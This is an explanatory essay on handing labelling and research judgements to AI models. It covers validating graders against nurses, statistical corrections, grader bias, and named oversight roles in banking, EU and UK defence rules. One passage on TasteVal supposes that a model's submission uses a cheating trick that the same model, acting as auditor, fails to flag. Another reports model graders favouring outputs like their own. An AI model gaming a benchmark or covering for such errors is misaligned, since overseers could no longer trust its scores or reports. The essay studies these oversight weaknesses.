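A nurse who spends a minute on each message would need about 167 hours to label 10,000, and would have to redo some of that work whenever the hospital revised its guide. Many teams therefore use a model grader, an AI model that labels data or scores outputs in place of a person. OpenAI uses one for HealthBench, its set of health conversations. Arora and colleagues compared the grader with the physicians who had marked the same replies. On five of the test's seven themes, the grader agreed with the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did.

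That is a good reason to trust the grader on HealthBench's criteria, but a much weaker one to trust the same model with the hospital's messages, which come from different patients and follow a different guide. The hospital has to check the model on those messages.

### From a sample to a handover

A cautious handover goes roughly like this:

1. Pick one narrow judgement, such as whether a message needs an answer today.
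2. Draw a random sample of messages and have several nurses judge each one separately, without seeing the model's answers.
3. Have someone who answers for the patients set the bar the model must reach.
4. Compare the model with the nurses, overall and on the urgent messages alone.
5. If the model passes, let it label the rest, and record its version and instructions.
6. Keep drawing new random samples for nurses to judge, with a rule for taking the work back.

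Teams are most likely to neglect the last step, checking the model after it takes over, because it has already passed its earlier tests. Suppose the model disagrees with the nurses on 4% of messages when it takes over. Each week a nurse judges 50 random messages, and the hospital suspends the model if she disagrees with it on five or more. If the disagreement rate stays at 4%, this check will raise a false alarm about one week in twenty. If a new web form raises the rate to 10%, the check has a 57% chance of catching the change in the first week and an 81% chance within two weeks.

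Fifty messages will include only about five urgent ones, though, too few to show that the model has begun missing a third of them. The nurse could read extra messages from patients at higher risk, as long as the team gives those messages less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

### The alternative annotator test

The hospital can't require the model to agree perfectly with nurses who disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with individual members of the group. They recommend at least three people and between 50 and 100 items. With three nurses and 100 messages, the test works as follows:

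1. Leave out nurse A and treat nurses B and C as the reference.
2. For each message, find the share of B and C who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as A.
3. Work out how often the model's share was at least as high as A's, and how often A's was at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from A's figure, because her time costs more. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
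5. Use a *t*-test to see whether the model's figure is significantly higher than what remains of A's. If so, the model beats her.
6. Repeat this for B and C, correct for having run several tests, and count how many nurses the model beats. It passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model does better than nurse A on 5 messages, she does better on 7, and they tie on 88. The model is then at least as good as her on 93% of messages, and she is at least as good as the model on 95%. The average difference is 0.02 in her favour, with a standard deviation of 0.348, so with an allowance of 0.2

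*t* = (0.02 − 0.20) / (0.348 / √100) ≈ −5.2

For a single test at the usual 5% level, a *t* below about −1.7 is significant. The model therefore counts as beating nurse A, even though she did slightly better. With an allowance of 0.05, *t* would be about −0.9 and the model would not beat her. The decision depends heavily on the allowance, and the head of nursing should set it because it is a judgement about how much accuracy the hospital will give up to save nurses' time.

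An allowance of 0.2 can also be dangerous when urgent messages are rare. If 10 of the 100 messages are urgent, all three nurses label every message correctly, and the model marks nothing as urgent, the model ties with each nurse on 90 messages and loses on 10. The average difference of 0.10 is significantly below 0.20 (*t* ≈ −3.3), so the model beats all three nurses under the test despite missing every urgent message. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels. The hospital could also run the ordinary test on a sample in which half the messages are urgent, and this model would fail.

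Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. With suitable instructions, at least one model passed on nine of them. The exception was comparing two chatbot conversations, a task close to the one that produces training labels for chatbots. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A team can therefore hand over only part of a judgement. For example, the hospital might let a model check whether a drafted reply includes the clinic's phone number and leave a nurse to decide whether it would calm a frightened patient.

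Those models are now old, but newer evidence is also mixed. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item, so it would suit nurses on different shifts. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that agreement within the panel does not fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the real-world setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

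Both tests measure agreement with people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels like the hospital's, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score. If most of the nurses overlook patients who are running out of medicine, a model can get that score by overlooking them too.

### Correcting a total

Sometimes the hospital needs only an overall figure. To plan staffing, it might want to know what share of last year's 10,000 messages were urgent. A model labels all of them and marks 12% as urgent. Nurses also judge a random 500, and in that sample their rate is 3 percentage points above the model's. The corrected estimate is 12% + 3% = 15%.

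This is the simplest case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining a few human labels with many machine-made ones. *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula for an average:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X*ⱼ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*(*X*ᵢ))

Here *f*(*X*) is the model's label for a message, 1 for urgent and 0 for not urgent, and *Y* is the nurses' label. The first term averages the model's labels over all *N* messages. The second averages the difference between the nurses' and the model's labels over the *n* messages that both labelled.

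The standard error is approximately

√( Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n* )

With 10,000 messages, the first part is tiny, so the error depends almost entirely on how many messages the nurses check and how much the differences vary from message to message. The table shows two invented models with the same 3-point gap.

| | Model that matches the nurses well | Model that matches them poorly |
|---|---|---|
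| Urgent to the nurses only, of 500 | 25 | 60 |
| Urgent to the model only, of 500 | 10 | 45 |
| Corrected estimate | 15% | 15% |
| 95% margin of error | ±2.4 points | ±4.1 points |

If the hospital used only the nurses' 500 labels, the margin would be ±3.1 points. The well-matched model is worth using, because the nurses would need to judge about 860 messages on their own to do as well, but the poorly matched one widens the margin. *PPI++* (2023) adapts to the quality of the predictions, so adding them should not widen the interval.

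The method makes no assumptions about how the model works, but *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives two conditions for how the team uses it. The checked messages must come from the same distribution as the rest, so nurses can't check only those that arrive in office hours. The model must also be independent of the checked sample. If the team rewrites the model's instructions until it does well on the 500 checked messages, the gap measured on those messages will be smaller than the gap in the other 9,500.

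Correcting the total doesn't correct any individual label. Even the well-matched model found only 50 of the 75 messages that the nurses judged urgent. Across 10,000 messages, the hospital would have a sound estimate of 1,500 urgent ones, but about 500 of those would still be labelled "not urgent". The hospital could use the estimate to plan staffing, but relying on the labels to answer patients would be unacceptable.

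### Biased graders and shared errors

A model grader can agree well with people on average and still favour one side of a comparison. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that model graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the graders' own, even after the researchers controlled for ability. Hong, at Epoch AI, found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

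Suppose the hospital compares two models for drafting replies, and its grader is a model from the same family as one of them. Nurses would approve 70% of the replies from each, but the grader approves 78% from the model in its own family and 70% from the other, creating a false 8-point lead. The hospital could remove this lead by having nurses grade a random sample of each model's replies and calculating a separate correction for each model. Applying a single correction to both would leave the lead in place.

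Adding another model grader is cheaper than paying nurses, but it helps less than it seems to because models often make the same mistakes. If two graders each miss 10% of dangerous replies and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If the second grader misses half of the replies the first one missed, 5% get past both. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

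ShiftMag's *The mundane work of writing code is going away* gives the common and sensible advice to assign different agents different roles, warning that a team that uses the same kind of agent everywhere will "just scale the same mistakes". However, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that changing supplier may not make the second opinion very independent. A laboratory result or a patient's later diagnosis would probably be a better check on the hospital's grader than a third language model.

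### Criteria that change during grading

Grading often changes people's minds about what they are looking for, though the nurses' criteria have stayed fixed in the example so far. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They studied nine practitioners using a tool they had built to help people write criteria for a language model's outputs and turn them into automatic checks. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them define the criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written all the criteria beforehand.

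Nine people are too few to show how common this is, but it is easy to see how it happens. The hospital's nurses might begin with the rule that every drafted reply must tell the patient when to seek emergency help. After reading thirty replies, they notice that the model tells everyone to call an ambulance if things get worse, including a man who asked about parking. They add a rule that the advice must fit the patient's problem. A model grader with only the original rule would keep giving the parking reply full marks. Its grades could also still match the nurses' earlier grades, which followed the original rule too.

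Criteria drift seems to conflict with the practice, in draft Annex 22 and elsewhere, of fixing acceptance criteria before a test. But a team that may never change its criteria cannot add anything it failed to anticipate at the start. The nurses can mostly reconcile the two by revising their criteria on a set of practice replies, then freezing them and testing on replies that nobody has seen. If the test reveals another gap, they record the result under the old criteria, write a new version and test again on new replies. The model grader also has to pass its comparison with the nurses again after each revision.

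This is another reason to keep sampling after the handover. The nurse's form should have space for her to record whether she agrees with the model, and to note anything that bothers her about the message or the reply that the guide doesn't cover.

### Choosing the next experiment

Models are also taking over decisions about what to try next, which matter more than any single label because they determine what a team learns. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model under test describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent carries it out and reports the results, and the model decides what to do next. It has 40 hours on one powerful chip to get the best score it can. Twenty-four human experts worked through the same coding agent under the same limits, and the best expert attempt on each of the eight tasks served as the baseline.

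The main measure is how much computing the model and the experts need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so a result that takes an expert 40 hours of computing would take the model about 17. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

This is strong evidence for handing over some research decisions, but the tasks favoured models because each had a fixed problem and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, experts first measured how much scores varied between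 repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

In TasteVal, an auditor built on Opus 5.5 looked for cheating in every run, and people confirmed each submission it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5 or three other leading models. Like re-reading only disputed labels, confirming only flagged cases can miss errors, in this case a trick that Opus 5.5 uses in a submission but doesn't recognise as cheating when it audits.

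In apparent contrast, Google DeepMind reported in the same month that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that AI research had not significantly accelerated end to end and that humans remained involved even as some components became automated.

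The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. TasteVal measures what a model can achieve when researchers have already chosen the problem and how to score it. Google DeepMind's figure describes work at one company, where engineers also have to decide which changes to make and fit them into shared systems. It doesn't separate changes the model could not have made alone from those where company rules or habit kept a person involved, or show how often the person improved the result. To find out how often they did, the company could let a model complete a random sample of low-risk changes alone and have engineers compare them with changes made with a person involved, without knowing which were which.

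Other tests suggest people are still better than models at deciding what is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Even the 77% estimate came after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and the benchmark had kept only the labels they felt strongly about. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

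*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. The agents received the records the laboratory had at the time and had to commit to a next step. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and the best agent met 40.8% of the marking criteria. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. However, the criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for proposing a better step.

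Models seem to do best when the result of a choice can quickly be measured as a number that shows whether the choice was good. When the only check is other people's opinion, the human comparison is also weaker, because experts disagree more. Calderon and colleagues note that this disagreement makes a model less likely to pass their test. Failure in such cases may mean that the model is poor or that the people have not worked out what they want.

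### What to hand over and what to keep

There is a strong case for delegating large volumes of routine work. If a nurse judges 500 messages instead of all 10,000, the work takes about 8 hours instead of 167, and the hospital can use some of the time saved to have difficult messages read twice. A fixed model also applies the same instructions throughout a night shift, although a language model's answers can still vary between runs. But consistency makes some errors worse. A tired nurse who mislabels 5% of messages will probably scatter her mistakes, while a model with the same error rate may mislabel nearly every message from patients who are running out of insulin. A second model trained on those labels would learn the systematic mistake much better than the scattered ones.

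People are harder to replace when the judgement needs authority. Someone must be able to reject the model's labels, spend money on new ones, and explain to a patient's family why the hospital relied on them. A model can produce a reason for each label, but the hospital can't hold it responsible for a bad label. After a handover, much of the human judgement goes into setting the criteria, the allowance and the rule for taking the work back, so the people who set these are answerable for labels they never read.

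How easily the hospital can undo a mistake also matters. It can correct a bad training label before the model is used with patients, but it can't undo the delay when a patient gets an answer two days too late. So the hospital could reasonably let a model label most of its training messages now, with a nurse checking 50 a week. People should still define "urgent" and make the release decision, even if a model's answers would match theirs nearly every time.

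Whether the grader should label the test set is harder to decide, because a good grader could make the test much larger. The nurses should still label it themselves, since labels from the grader would hide its mistakes.

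## Turning a commitment into a named role

Policies on AI often contain a sentence such as "humans remain responsible for the system's decisions". Such a sentence changes nobody's work, because it doesn't specify who is responsible for which decision. Documents from US bank supervisors and the UK's defence ministry, along with an EU code of practice, are meant to turn this kind of commitment into specific jobs. They are good at assigning people to watch over a system but weaker at specifying who can refuse to let it go ahead.

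### From a sentence to a job

The hospital could convert its own commitment in seven steps:

1. List the decisions that the commitment covers, stage by stage.
2. Name one person to make each decision, and a deputy.
3. State what evidence that person must see first.
4. Give that person the power to stop the work, and settle what happens if they don't answer.
5. Name someone independent to check the decision.
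6. Fix what the record must contain.
7. State who can appeal, to whom, by when, and what happens to the system in the meantime.

The first step is hard because people make many decisions without recognising them as decisions. A data scientist who removes messages of fewer than ten words may think of it as tidying up. One way to find such choices is to go through every number, rule and file in the project and ask who chose it and what else they could have chosen. The software's default cut-off of 0.5 belongs on the list too, even though nobody at the hospital chose it.

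Each decision needs one decider because people who share a decision can each assume that somebody else has checked the details. The head of nursing can consult colleagues about what "urgent" means, as long as everyone knows that she decides. She also needs the right to refuse to decide until she has seen the evidence. If the team shows her a slide that reads "95% accurate" on the morning of the launch, she would be approving the system without being able to judge it.

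A named person's power to stop a launch depends on what happens when they don't respond. Suppose a hospital's model goes live on Friday unless the head of nursing objects. If she is on holiday, it could go live without anyone having approved it. Requiring her signature prevents this. Managers will find that rule irritating because her absence delays the launch, but a deputy with the same powers removes most of the delay.

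Appeals need a deadline and a rule for what happens while they are pending. Without them, a nurse who challenges the definition of "urgent" in March might get her answer in September, after the model has applied the disputed definition for six months.

### Effective challenge at banks

Banks met this problem early because they had long used statistical models to decide on loans and estimate losses. A model can be wrong, or people can use a sound model for the wrong purpose, and the staff who built it or profit from it are badly placed to notice. Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) therefore called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

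The phrase alone is about as vague as "humans remain responsible", but the guidance breaks it into three conditions. Challengers need incentives to find faults, which are stronger when they work separately from the developers and their pay reflects the quality of their reviews. They need the technical competence to understand the model and enough knowledge of the business to see how people use it. They also need influence, which comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. The guidance then divides the work among several roles.

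| Role | What the holder may decide | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner, in a business unit | How the unit uses the model | Must make sure that the model has gone through validation and approval |
| Validators | Which faults to raise with developers and users, and which to take higher | Generally no responsibility for building or using the model, and no stake in the verdict |
| Risk-control staff | Whether to restrict a model's use, and whether to allow a temporary exception to validation | Exceptions need controls such as deadlines and limits on use |
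| Internal audit | Whether the whole arrangement works | Auditors who did validation work can't assess the arrangement |
| Board and senior management | Policies, and how much model risk to tolerate | The board usually delegates the work but keeps ultimate responsibility |

According to the guidance, people who use a model every day know the business but are more likely to challenge its results when those results hurt them. The hospital's nurses would probably complain about false alarms, which interrupt their work, long before they complained about missed messages, which make their shift quieter. A hospital that relied on users' complaints would therefore hear mostly about false alarms, the less dangerous kind of error.

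If validation finds significant faults, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight limits, until the faults are resolved. For faults too severe to fix, the text reads "the model should be rejected", but it doesn't specify whether the owner, the control staff or senior management should reject it.

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge, but the challengers now need expertise, independence, and enough standing and influence to bring about change. The new text is shorter and looser. It no longer recommends linking validators' pay to the quality of their work or reviewing every model at least once a year, and it doesn't explicitly say that control staff can restrict a model. The guidance applies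 mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law.

The revision also states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk department. This is fair, since a validation department can have its own director and reporting line and still approve everything. But the details missing from the revision gave validators something to cite when a manager pushed back. A written power to restrict a model is also easier to check than "standing".

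The Federal Reserve and its partners left generative AI and AI agents out of the revision because both are new and changing fast. If the hospital were a bank, the guidance would cover the model that sorts messages but not a language model that drafts replies. The hospital would have to design its own controls for the drafting model.

### Who owns the risk under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, as the European Commission notes, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 of them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides responsibility for systemic risk, the large-scale harm that such models could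 cause, into four parts:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another independent body, which supervises how the company assesses and reduces risk.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run research or products. They manage the risk and the response to serious incidents, and they assign parts of the work to managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk assessments and must not also run research or product development.
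- **Assurance** goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

A company that follows this model automatically counts as meeting the requirement to define responsibilities, but it can choose a different structure. Smaller companies can simplify the model, for example by giving oversight to a single board member.

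If the head of research owns the risk, research staff can't treat safety as another department's problem. This choice may seem odd, because the head of research usually wants to launch the model. At the hospital, the manager who wants shorter queues would have to own the risk of missed messages, and a colleague with no stake in the queues would monitor how well she managed it.

The code also requires that the people with these responsibilities have suitable staff, money, information and computing power, which most role descriptions leave out. A chief risk officer who can't run tests on the model has to rely on what the research department chooses to report. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people actually use, and no retaliation against anyone who gives regulators information they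 reasonably believe to be true.

Before a company puts a model on the market, it has to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. The commitment on responsibilities doesn't assign the decision on acceptability to any of its four roles, which involve overseeing, managing, supporting and giving assurance, and none of them comes with an explicit power to approve or refuse a model. A company could leave the decision to the executives who own the risk, and then the head of product would judge whether the product was safe enough to sell. The largest developers assign it in their own policies, mostly to their chief executives or other leaders. The code does require companies to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and to show them to the EU's AI Office on request.

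### Approval levels in UK defence

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to every defence project that includes AI. Its most useful feature is that a project's ethical risk determines how senior the person or body approving it must be.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
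| Major | A body for the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The command or agency that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

This arrangement keeps ministers out of decisions about routine software and stops a local manager from approving something that could cause serious harm. But it depends on the rating, and the paragraph that requires a rating doesn't name who assigns it. The ministry bases the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. A team could therefore promise a human check, lower its rating from major to moderate, and keep the decision at a lower level. The hospital would face the same temptation if it planned for a nurse to read the slow queue and assumed she would notice every missed message.

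JSP 936 also has a stop rule. When severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or a catastrophic risk is present, "deployment or development must be halted" until people can manage the risk. The rule is compulsory and covers systems still in development, which is unusual. But again, the sentence doesn't specify who must halt the work. The bank guidance and the EU code have the same gap at almost the same point, and in all three texts a passive verb hides it. A hospital writing its own rules could search the draft for phrases like "must be halted", "should be rejected" and "is acceptable", and add a name to each.

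Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer makes sure that all the organisation's AI projects have suitable checks and creates any roles those projects need. When a system moves from developers to users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. This is probably the officer's clearest decision, because someone who must accept a risk can presumably decline it. The ministry also recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and an independent ethics check for large or ethically risky projects. The ethics manager may also hold another post, such as safety manager, if the ministry can show that the person is competent and independent enough.

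A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described how the role was working. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had nominated an officer. The report describes the job as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The officers set up processes, delegate to experts and provide an annual statement on their organisation's use of AI. They don't test or certify systems and aren't responsible for putting them into operation. Every statement identified a need for more suitably qualified staff, and some technical experts were supporting an officer on top of their main job.

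This mostly favourable account comes from the ministry itself and mentions no system that an officer stopped or changed. Such cases may exist, since a defence ministry has reasons not to publicise them, but without an example a reader can't tell whether the officers have influence or only responsibility.

The same title can also cover very different jobs. At the SSRO, a small body that regulates defence contracts awarded without competition, the officer mainly gives guidance and keeps the organisation's use of AI, including Microsoft's Copilot, under review. The College of Policing's *Suggested roles and responsibilities* (2025) assigns the main decision more definitely, making the chief constable responsible for authorising both the purchase of AI tools and their use in the force.

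### How authority works in practice

Written roles often don't match what people do. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) examines how a software company built a customer support chatbot. Two of the engineers kept diaries of the project, reviewed each other's entries and checked them against project records. The researchers also interviewed eight people with at least three years' experience building, assessing or governing AI systems.

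The company's first prototype looked up passages in its manuals and had a language model write answers from them. Those answers often differed from the way support staff solved customers' problems. The engineers replaced the prototype with a system built around procedures that people had written, and used fixed rules to route each question. They still used language models for smaller tasks, such as helping to classify a question and picking out details from it. The engineers also built a web page where support staff could update topics, specify which details the chatbot had to collect, and log questions that it couldn't resolve.

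Across the diaries and interviews, Suksakul and colleagues found that people negotiated who had the authority to decide. The outcome depended on the task, their expertise and their confidence in the system's output, and it often gave people authority beyond their formal roles. When automatic scores conflicted with expert judgement, teams revised the design.

The evidence is thin. It comes from one chatbot, two engineers describing their own work, and eight interviewees whom the researchers found through their own networks. The paper acknowledges the small sample and the reliance on self-reports. It describes general patterns rather than particular disputes, so a reader can't see who overruled whom. The finding is still plausible, because the support staff knew something that wasn't in the manuals and that the engineers didn't know. The web page may also have given them more authority than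 a line in an organisation chart would have, because it let them change what the chatbot told customers.

Fixed roles still matter even if people will sort out authority among themselves, because negotiation favours whoever is in the room and speaks with confidence. A night nurse who has seen three dangerous delays may not be at the project meeting, so a written right of appeal helps her more than it helps the data scientist who attends every week.

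Research on people who apply ethics principles inside technology companies shows what can happen without such rights. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd studied "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, who worked in companies that preferred technical fixes, trusted their engineers to know best, and treated the market as a limit on what ethics principles could require. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and found that companies commonly acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and that it was often unclear who was accountable.

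*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues, looked at staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They had to persuade product teams to change their practices, and three things got in their way. Companies organised their work around product launches, so an ethical concern looked like a delay. Managers rewarded measurable results, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the ethics staff relied on. Raising a problem could also put a person's career at risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

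These studies rely mainly on what ethics staff said about their own frustrations, and a product manager might describe the same events as sensible compromises. They also predate most current AI law. But their accounts closely fit the bank supervisors' three conditions. The ethics staff often had the competence, but the incentives worked against them and their influence depended on persuasion. Hiring more ethics staff without changing the incentives or the staff's influence would probably lead to more reports but little change in a company's products.

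### The hospital's role table

The table below applies the seven steps to the hospital's main decisions. The posts and figures are invented. The clinical audit lead reports to the hospital's board and gains nothing from the launch, and the statistician works for another hospital.

| Decision | Decider | Evidence | Threshold | Independent checker | Record | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What "urgent" means | Head of nursing | Nurses' verdicts on 300 messages, by patient group; patients' views | Every danger that a nurse raised is either in the definition or left out for a stated reason | Emergency doctor outside the project | Each version, with the cases left out and why | Any nurse or patient representative, to the patient safety committee |
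| Which messages to use | Head of patient records | Counts by age, language and clinic; 400 messages read from each clinic | No clinic with over 5% damaged messages | Clinical audit lead | Sources accepted and rejected; sample of removed messages | Any team member, to the committee |
| A disputed label | Named doctor | The message, without the nurses' answers | Revise the guide if nurses differ on more than 1 message in 10 | Second doctor, who re-reads 20 rulings a month | Both labels, the ruling and the reason | Either nurse, to the committee |
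| The pass mark | Head of nursing | Duty nurse's results; time that false alarms would take | At least the duty nurse's 92 in 100, fixed before the test | Statistician | Figure, reasons and date | Any nurse or patient representative, to the committee |
| An acceptable gap between patient groups | Medical director | Results under every reasonable way of counting; the missed messages | A gap over 5 points needs a known cause and a remedy | Statistician | All the analyses, including those the team rejected | Patient representative, to the committee |
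| Release | Medical director | Test results, checkers' reports, staffing rota | All pass marks met and enough nurses on every shift | Clinical audit lead, who can block it | Signed decision, with any dissent | Medical director or any checker, to the board |
| Stopping the model in use | Nurse in charge of the shift | Weekly check of 50 messages; complaints | 5 disagreements in 50, or any serious harm | Clinical audit lead | Time, reason and who allowed the restart | Medical director, to the committee |

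In the last row, the nurse in charge can stop the model immediately, but only the medical director can restart it. If the model is stopped by mistake, nurses read every message for a few hours, as they did before, whereas a mistaken restart could delay help for someone having a heart attack. So it makes sense to require less authority to stop the model than to restart it.

The head of nursing makes two of the decisions and could easily also sit on the patient safety committee. If she does, she has to leave the room when the committee hears an appeal against one of her decisions. The medical director may be under pressure to cut waiting times, so the audit lead can block a release, and only the board can overrule the block.

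Messages from patients who are about to run out of medicine show how the table works. Suppose a nurse finds two of these messages in the slow queue. Two disagreements are too few to stop the model, so she appeals to the committee about the definition of "urgent", and the committee has two weeks to answer. About 30 such messages arrive each week, so some 60 could wait too long before the committee rules. The hospital therefore needs an interim rule, such as sending every message that mentions a prescription to the fast queue while the appeal is open. If the committee changes the definition, the team has to relabel the affected messages, retrain the model and test it again, and the medical director has to approve the new version. Under a general commitment to human responsibility, the nurse might only have mentioned the two messages to a colleague.

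### When a role table is only paperwork

One objection is that the hospital could fill in this table in an afternoon and change nothing. A busy head of nursing might sign whatever the team sends her, and the audit lead might sign because she did. If a patient then comes to harm, the hospital has complete records and somebody to blame. Elish (2019) called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. The table would then leave the head of nursing worse off and patients no safer.

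The experience of ethics staff suggests that this is a real danger. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC offered bank supervisors a good way to detect it. They said that influence may show in "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation led a bank to change a model or how it used one, and that independence should also be judged by actions and outcomes. Someone checking whether a role exists only on paper should therefore ask which models changed, and who made the developers change them, before reading any job descriptions.

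A large bank can answer that question better than a hospital. Suppose one validation in five should lead to a change. If a bank has validated 30 models and changed none, something is almost certainly wrong, because that would happen by chance about one time in 800. A hospital with three models would see no changes about half the time even if its checker were excellent, so it has to look for other signs.

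A named role needs time set aside for it, because someone who performs it on top of a full-time job will usually put the full-time job first. If the head of nursing needs two days to read the disputed messages and the test report, her rota should show two days free of other work. The EU code's requirement for resources and the shortage of qualified staff in UK defence both concern this problem.

Another question is what happens when the checker and the decider disagree. A checker whose next promotion depends on the medical director will find fewer faults in the medical director's project. The hospital can reduce that pressure by having the board appoint the checker and set her pay. The hospital should also keep her written objections, including those it overrules. If an overruled objection later proves right, managers have a reason to take the next one seriously.

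The table should also be short. If the hospital listed 60 decisions, the table would have over 400 cells, and people would copy most of them from the row above. The hospital should keep full rows for decisions that could harm patients or that it can't easily reverse, and leave choices such as the data format to the team. The approval levels in JSP 936 follow the same reasoning. In the ministry's 2025 report, the Army warned that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic", which is easier to achieve when minor decisions need only lower-level approval.

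The table should also change when practice does. If the chatbot study is right that authority often moves beyond formal roles, some rows will soon be wrong. For example, the named doctor may always be in surgery, so a senior nurse settles most disputed labels. The hospital should then either give the nurse the role, with its evidence and protection, or give the doctor time to do it. Changing nothing would be the worst choice, because the doctor would answer for the nurse's rulings.

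The hospital can also practise stopping the model. Before launch, the nurse in charge could switch it off for an hour on an ordinary weekday while the staff sort messages by hand. If she has to phone three managers for permission, or nobody remembers how to work without the model, the last row of the hospital's table is not yet true.

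## Checking that people in these roles exercise judgement

The hospital now has a named doctor to rule on disputed labels, an audit lead who can block a release and a nurse who can stop the model. After a year, its records may show a signature in every box, but they would look the same if the people signing had read nothing. So the hospital has to ask whether each of them was in a position to judge well, and then test whether they did.

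### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system reduces its risks effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The person can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
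- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong, which actions are available and what each would do.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars may lose this if the job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk.

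On this account, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. The hospital can also use them to check whether it is assigning blame fairly, since a doctor who never saw the disputed message shouldn't take the blame for the ruling.

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, turn the conditions into more practical questions. For monitoring, they ask whether the right information reaches the overseer and whether she notices it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether she is able to act and whether the action is feasible at that moment. They also provide a template for recording the answers. When they filled it in for a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the work to the other.

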